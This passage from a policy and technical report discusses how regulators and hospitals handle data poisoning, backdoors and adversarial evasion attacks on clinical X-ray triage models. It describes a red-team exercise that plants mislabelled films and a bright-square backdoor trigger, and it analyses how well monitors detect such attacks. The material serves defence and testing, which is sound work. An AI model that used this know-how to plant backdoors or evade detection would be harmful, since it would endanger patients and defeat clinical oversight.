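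The draft follows the law closely, with separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial attacks. It also has clauses on testing resistance to poisoning and on what testers should assume the attacker knows. These would fill a gap in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's list of red-team tasks, which omits poisoning.

Some of the European definitions would also help hospitals. The definition of data poisoning includes tampering with documents that a model retrieves during use, although Article 15 mentions only training data. Integrity means the "property of accuracy and completeness". An authorised physician's note that contains an invented history would fail this definition because the history is false, but it would keep its integrity under HHS's definition.

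CEN and CENELEC say the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protection is adequate. They also accept that some techniques may not be reasonably attainable, and that a provider can then use alternatives and justify them in writing. The table of contents shows the clause on acceptance criteria starting on the same page as four other headings, so it is probably too short to set separate thresholds for X-rays, ECGs and clinical notes.

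### Judging sufficiency without an agreed test

Suppose a company reports that a PGD attack lowers its X-ray model's accuracy from 95 to 70 per cent, and that its data checks find 60 of 100 deliberately mislabelled films. One notified body might accept these results because a radiologist reads every film. Another might reject them because a film that the model wrongly ranks as normal could wait for hours. Both could defend their decisions, since Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. A third might approve the device based on its written procedures, without ever asking for the figures.

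Medtech Insight's *Avoiding MDR Pitfalls On Cybersecurity* reports an alleged disagreement between notified bodies and manufacturers over which products must show that they meet the Medical Device Regulation's cybersecurity requirements. Disputes about adversarial examples are likely to be harder to settle than those about conventional cybersecurity because the results depend on the attack and its settings.

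Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "other relevant performance metrics", but does not list cybersecurity among them. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), find shortcomings in these provisions and want their analysis to inform standards and benchmarks. They argue that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance. If so, a benchmark for robustness could include accuracy under attack.

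Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy, but not its accuracy under attack. A hospital could therefore buy a device that a notified body has approved and still not know how it performed in adversarial tests, or whether anyone ran them. As with FDA submissions, the hospital would have to ask the manufacturer.

### The argument about duplication

MedTech Europe, which represents the medical technology industry, objects to manufacturers facing parallel requirements under device law and the AI Act. It and other associations wanted device law to be the only route to compliance. Manufacturers already run a quality management system, manage risks throughout a device's life, prepare technical documentation and pay a notified body to check the results. A second set of rules on the same subjects could add cost without making the device safer, and small companies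 would find that cost hardest to afford.

EU lawmakers reply in the Omnibus that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it, because it addresses AI-specific risks, including vulnerability to attacks by third parties. MDCG's comment that device law does not explicitly address such risks supports this position. The general cybersecurity requirements in device law may be broad enough to include poisoning, as a manufacturer could argue, but relying on them would leave notified bodies with the same uncertainty that HIPAA investigators face under a general duty.

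The industry's complaint about duplication is stronger for procedures than for requirements on specific attacks. Two overlapping risk management systems would be wasteful, but the Act already lets manufacturers combine them. A test for poisoned training data duplicates nothing if device law doesn't already require one. Lawmakers could give manufacturers a single route to compliance by copying Article 15(5) into the device regulations. The Omnibus takes a similar approach to machinery by requiring the Commission to add the AI Act's relevant requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

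## Comparing the proposals and testing their protections in a hospital

The seven proposals and rules differ in legal force, how directly they address attacks on AI, and who checks the evidence. None sets a measured level of resistance that a model must reach.

| Proposal or rule | Whom it binds | Names poisoning and evasion? | Evidence | Measured threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan by Abtahi and colleagues | Nobody | Mainly poisoning | Earlier experiments and expert judgement | None |
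| Guide by the Health Sector Coordinating Council | Organisations that adopt it | Both | Policies, records and test reports | None; the hospital sets its own |
| NIST's draft AI profile | Nobody, unless a contract or government requires it | Both | The organisation's own assessment | None |
| HITRUST AI certification | AI providers that want the certificate | Both | Documents and samples that an outside assessor checks | None for the model's behaviour |
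| FDA rules and draft AI guidance | Device makers, though the guidance is not binding | Both, in the draft guidance | Threat models, controls and security tests | None |
| Proposed HIPAA Security Rule | Health plans, most providers and their contractors, if HHS finalises it | Neither | Inventory, written risk analysis and yearly verification | None for AI models |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI, from August 2028 for medical devices | Both | Technical documentation that a notified body assesses | None; the level must be "appropriate" |

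### What they share and where they differ

A hospital could meet much of this with one set of records. The hospital would list its AI systems and the sources of their training data, name the people who can change either, and assess how someone might attack each system. It would also test every update and plan how to withdraw a model that has gone wrong. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises compliance teams to keep a "crosswalk", a table that links each AI control to the regulations it helps meet, so that an auditor can trace one to the other.

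The seven texts differ most in legal force. Article 15 is the only binding one that names both poisoning and evasion, and device makers have until 2028 to comply. None of the seven currently gives an American hospital a binding duty that mentions either attack.

The FDA, European notified bodies and HITRUST's assessors can demand evidence from the companies they examine, but a hospital that follows NIST's profile or the council's guide checks its own compliance. If the hospital also retrains an X-ray model for its own use, it may never face an outside reviewer.

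The council tells hospitals to set their own minimum security criteria before a system goes live. It also tells governance committees to reject any tool with an unmitigated cybersecurity risk that could endanger patients, whatever its clinical benefit. A committee can hardly apply that rule to an X-ray model without measuring how the model behaves under attack.

### Robust accuracy, detection rate and time to detection

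Suppose a hospital takes 200,000 chest X-rays a year and ranks them with a triage model. A radiologist reads every X-ray, and the hospital retrains the model every three months on its own X-rays and labels.

Robust accuracy is the share of test films that the model still classifies correctly when someone attacks all of them:

$$A_{\text{rob}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i\big]$$

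Here $x_i$ is a film, $y_i$ is its correct label and $\delta_i$ is the attack's change to the film, within the limit $\varepsilon$. The term in the sum is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. An attack such as PGD may miss the worst changes, so the result is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against those changes. The hospital should record the attack's settings with the result.

Overall accuracy can hide missed cases of disease. If 10 per cent of films show pneumonia and the model classifies 95 per cent of the rest correctly, an attack that made it miss every case of pneumonia would still leave its accuracy at 85.5 per cent. The hospital should therefore report accuracy separately for films with and without disease. For a triage model, it should also record how far an attacked film falls in the queue, because a lower score can delay the reading even if the label stays the same.

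The detection rate is the share of planted poisoned films that the hospital's checks flag before training. It needs a false alarm rate beside it, since a check that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Flagging a film is also different from recognising an attack. If a check has a 1 per cent chance of flagging each poisoned film independently, its chance of flagging at least one of 250 is

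$$1 - 0.99^{250} \approx 92\%.$$

But if a clerk corrects that one label and moves on, the other 249 films stay in the training set.

Time to detection runs from the arrival of the first poisoned film until someone recognises the attack. The results must include attacks that nobody finds. If staff find six of ten planted attacks after an average of two weeks but miss the other four for the whole 12-week exercise, reporting only the two-week average would be misleading.

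The hospital can estimate some detection times in advance. Suppose a technician relabels five pneumonia films a week as normal. The hospital takes about 3,850 films a week and expects 385 pneumonia labels, with a standard deviation of about 19 from chance. After $w$ weeks the shortfall is $5w$, and the standard deviation of the total is about $19\sqrt{w}$. The shortfall takes about 125 weeks to reach three standard deviations.

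If the hospital counts labels for each account separately, and the technician handles a tenth of the films, the same shortfall takes about 12.5 weeks to detect. Staff should compare her labels with those of colleagues who handled similar patients in the same weeks. The calculation takes almost no effort, and it could show a hospital that its existing check is too slow to be useful.

### Planting false films

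To measure detection properly, the hospital needs to poison a copy of its own training pipeline. The copy must not be able to write to the live image archive or release a model for clinical use. It contains patient data, so it needs the same privacy protections as the original. Someone outside the retraining team plants the poisoned films and keeps a sealed list of them.

| What to plant | What the hospital learns |
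|---|---|
| Pneumonia films labelled as normal, across all patients | Whether label counts and rereading find plain mislabelling |
| The same false labels in one patient group only | Whether staff compare groups, and whether they consider causes other than bias |
| Films with a small bright square and the label "normal" | Whether any check looks for a trigger |
| Films with altered pixels and correct labels | Whether any check examines the images as well as the labels |
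| Correctly labelled films of rare diseases | How much good data the checks throw away |

A batch of 250 films is a reasonable start because many published scenarios use about that number. The hospital should repeat the test with 100 and 25 films, since a check that detects a large batch may miss a small one. If the hospital plants 100 films and finds 60, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 50 to 69 per cent. That is precise enough to tell a good check from a poor one, but not to rank two similar products.

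The team then lets the remaining poisoned films through and trains one model on them and a control model on the same data without the poison. Training each version several times helps, because models can differ by chance even when their data are identical. If the poisoned model misses pneumonia on films with the bright square and the control model doesn't, the backdoor works. If both miss it, the square may be covering part of the lung.

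Staff who do not know which model is which should next run the poisoned model through the hospital's ordinary acceptance tests. The most useful result of the exercise may be whether they would have released it. Afterwards, the hospital has to delete the poisoned models and the planted films. The Health Sector Coordinating Council already asks for secure decommissioning so that outdated models cannot return to clinical use, and a deliberately poisoned model left on a shared drive is a much greater risk than an outdated one.

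Staff who know that an exercise is under way will look harder than usual. Spreading the planted films over several months would reduce this effect, but the copied pipeline would have to keep running throughout. The hospital's own staff can also only plant attacks they can think of, so an outsider could usefully design at least one.

### Rehearsing rollback

The Health Sector Coordinating Council says each deployment must include a rollback plan and documented contingency operations. An untested plan may fail for ordinary reasons, such as the old model no longer running on the current software.

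In the rehearsal, the exercise leader announces that one account's labels have been unreliable since a date six months ago. The team has to find every model trained on those labels, switch to ordering the queue by hand, and choose the latest model from before that date. It restores that model in the test environment, checks its hash and runs it on recent films. The hospital records how long the team took to withdraw the suspect model and how long it took to get a working replacement. The hospital may also find that its archive holds no clean model.

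The team also has to decide which patients to check. The suspect model has ranked about 100,000 films in six months, too many to reread. If the restored model disagrees with it on 4 per cent of them, radiologists could start with those 4,000. This would miss any case that both models got wrong.

### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose the hospital's testers take 300 films with pneumonia from 300 different patients, attack each one with PGD, and fail every time to hide the disease. The true success rate $p$ of this attack may still be above zero. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

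$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If about 300 attempted attacks all fail, the testers can rule out a success rate above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures.

An attacker can try repeatedly, which weakens the protection offered by a bound of 1 per cent. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

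The bound also depends on what counts as an attempt. If the testers made 30 attempts on films from each of ten patients, and the result depended mostly on the patient, the 300 attempts would be closer to ten independent ones, and the bound would be about 26 per cent. For poisoning, an attempt is a whole training run, because the test is whether a given set of false films produces a compromised model. Few hospitals could carry out 300 training runs, and ten runs without a working backdoor would again leave a bound of about 26 per cent. It therefore makes more sense to measure how many poisoned films the checks catch.

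The largest limitation is that the bound covers only the attack, settings and model that were tested. It does not cover a larger $\varepsilon$, a patch or an image generator. When the hospital retrains in three months, the model will be different, so the hospital will need to repeat at least part of the test.

### Ten thousand flagged films

The hospital might also buy a monitor that flags unusual films as they reach the model. If it flags 5 per cent of 200,000 films a year, it will flag 10,000, or about 27 a day. Nobody knows how many attacks there are, so the hospital can't tell in advance how many of the flagged films would be real attacks.

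If one film in 10,000 carries an attack, or 20 films a year, and the monitor catches 80 per cent of them, it finds 16. Only one flagged film in 625 is a true attack, although the monitor is 16 times better than picking films at random. The table keeps the total at 10,000 flags and varies the number of attacks.

| Attacked films a year | Attacks among the flagged films | Share of flagged films that are attacks |
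|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.16% |
| 200 | 160 | 1.6% |

An ordinary hospital would probably face far fewer than twenty attacks a year, and the top row is the most likely. At three minutes a film, the extra review would take 500 hours a year, and reviewers who have never seen a real attack would soon start dismissing flags without checking the films.

A triage model allows a simpler response. A radiologist reads every film anyway, so the software can ignore the model's ranking of a flagged film and move it up the queue. This protects the patient without anyone having to decide whether the film is an attack, but it slightly delays other patients.

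Staff can count flags by source to find the attacker. A clinic that sends 400 films a year would normally have about 20 flagged. If all 20 attacked films came from that clinic, the expected number would rise to 35, an excess of more than three standard deviations. That would justify calling the clinic, though a new scanner could also explain the excess.

### How many organisations test their models

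Surveys of adversarial testing rarely report health care separately. The best-known figures come from IBM's yearly study of organisations that have had a data breach. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that 25 per cent of the 602 organisations in the 2026 study, from 17 industries, carried out adversarial testing or red teaming of their AI. The 2025 figure was 22 per cent, consistent with the statement in ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* that over three-quarters did no such testing.

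The increase is small enough that it could be chance even if the samples had been random, which they were not. The researchers chose organisations by judgement and think their sample leans towards those with more mature security programmes. The organisations also reported their own practices. A one-day red-team exercise that only tried to make a chatbot swear would presumably count, so the share that has tested a model for poisoning is likely to be lower.

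A survey by Kiteworks, which sells data security products, is consistent with this. The manufacturing brief of *Data Security and Compliance Risk* puts AI red teaming at 7 per cent in that industry, 11 points below the average for all industries. In the main report (2025), 29 per cent of respondents named poisoned training data as a top security concern, but only 22 per cent validated data before training.

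In the main report, 64 per cent of health care respondents had no AI-based anomaly detection for incident response, and 77 per cent had not tested how quickly they could recover or how much data they would lose. But the survey had 225 respondents across ten industries, and both percentages would be consistent with a health care group of only 22 people. The figures are not a reliable estimate for the sector, but they give a hospital reason to check its own anomaly detection and recovery testing.

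Censinet (2026) produced a benchmark specific to health care with the American Hospital Association, the Health Sector Coordinating Council and others. It found that 70 per cent of organisations had an AI governance committee but only 30 per cent had an organisation-wide AI inventory. A hospital that doesn't know which models it runs cannot test them all. The sample was again small, at 54 organisations (*2026 Healthcare Cybersecurity & AI Benchmarking Study Executive Summary*, 2026), and Censinet sells inventory software.

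The same benchmark found that organisations that develop or integrate AI themselves did markedly better on identifying and measuring its risks. Censinet suggests that this work forces them to evaluate models. Having more specialists could also explain both the in-house work and the better results.

Interest appears to be growing. Akamai, another security vendor, reports that health care organisations rank securing AI against attacks as their top cybersecurity priority. Across all industries, the share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools rose from 37 per cent in 2025 to 64 per cent in 2026, according to Kiteworks' *WEF Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026). Such a process may be just a questionnaire, so the 64 per cent figure is compatible with the much lower figures for adversarial testing.

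### The case for spending on ransomware first

A hospital's security chief could reasonably object to these proposals because ransomware and stolen passwords have already harmed patients, while no one has confirmed that poisoned clinical models have. In February 2024, attackers used stolen credentials to enter an account without multifactor authentication at Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims. HIT Consultant puts the number of people affected at about 190 million. In a survey of hospitals a month later, cited in Thoropass' *The State of Health Security 2026* (2026), 74 per cent reported a direct effect on patient care, including delays in authorising necessary treatment.

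More recent data also support the objection. EY and KLAS Research surveyed 100 health care executives, and 59 per cent reported clinical consequences from cyber incidents, such as delayed treatment (EY, 2025). The main threats were phishing, third-party breaches and malware. Emerging Europe reports that ransomware attackers were involved in 39 per cent of breaches across all industries in IBM's 2026 study. The American Hospital Association (AHA) calls ransomware attacks on hospitals "threat-to-life" crimes.

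Money is also short. *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis* (Geller, 2026) lists funding constraints among the causes of serious hacking risks. *Healthcare leaders see a fatal cyber incident as inevitable* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes medical practices that run old software, skip vulnerability assessments and lack basic controls. An exercise with poisoned X-rays would waste such a practice's money.

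The security chief can also estimate the cost of ordinary breaches. *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average* (Diaz, 2026) reports IBM's 2026 average cost of a health care breach. At that cost, a safeguard that costs US$100,000 a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of an average breach by about 1.5 percentage points. Nobody can do this calculation for data poisoning because its frequency and cost are unknown.

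One reply is that the two budgets overlap, since multifactor authentication keeps a thief with a stolen password out of both the training data and the billing system. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that about one in five organisations in the study had a breach involving an AI model or application, and that 92 per cent of those lacked proper access controls for AI. The causes were often familiar, such as badly configured cloud services. IBM sells access control products, but the finding fits what conventional controls are known to do.

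Backups bought to protect against ransomware do not automatically cover AI systems, though. In the Kiteworks survey, 68 per cent of organisations had backups that nobody could alter, but 53 per cent could not recover their AI training data after an incident. A hospital has to choose to back up old models and training sets too, and to keep them for longer than ransomware alone would require.

The other reply is that ransomware is more likely to be documented than poisoning, because ransomware comes with a demand for payment, while a poisoned model may go on producing plausible answers for a year. This is a good reason not to treat the absence of cases as proof of safety, but it can't justify spending any particular sum, because the number of unseen attacks could be zero. IBM's study includes data poisoning and model evasion among the types of AI incident that organisations reported, so such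 attacks may be happening somewhere. But those reports come from interviews across many industries and do not establish an attack on a clinical model.

The security chief is right that most hospitals should put multifactor authentication, tested backups and supported software in place before adversarial training or a monitor that produces 10,000 flags a year. Alongside those first three, hospitals can add some AI measures that take little work, such as counting labels by account, comparing each new model with the old one film by film, and keeping dated copies of models and data.

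The hospital in the example chose to retrain its model on labels from its own staff, so it also has an obligation to run the planting exercise. It should budget for the exercise as part of retraining, alongside computing time and radiologists' labels, so that the exercise doesn't compete with ransomware defences for the same money. If the hospital can't afford the exercise, it can use a fixed version of the model and leave retraining to someone who can.
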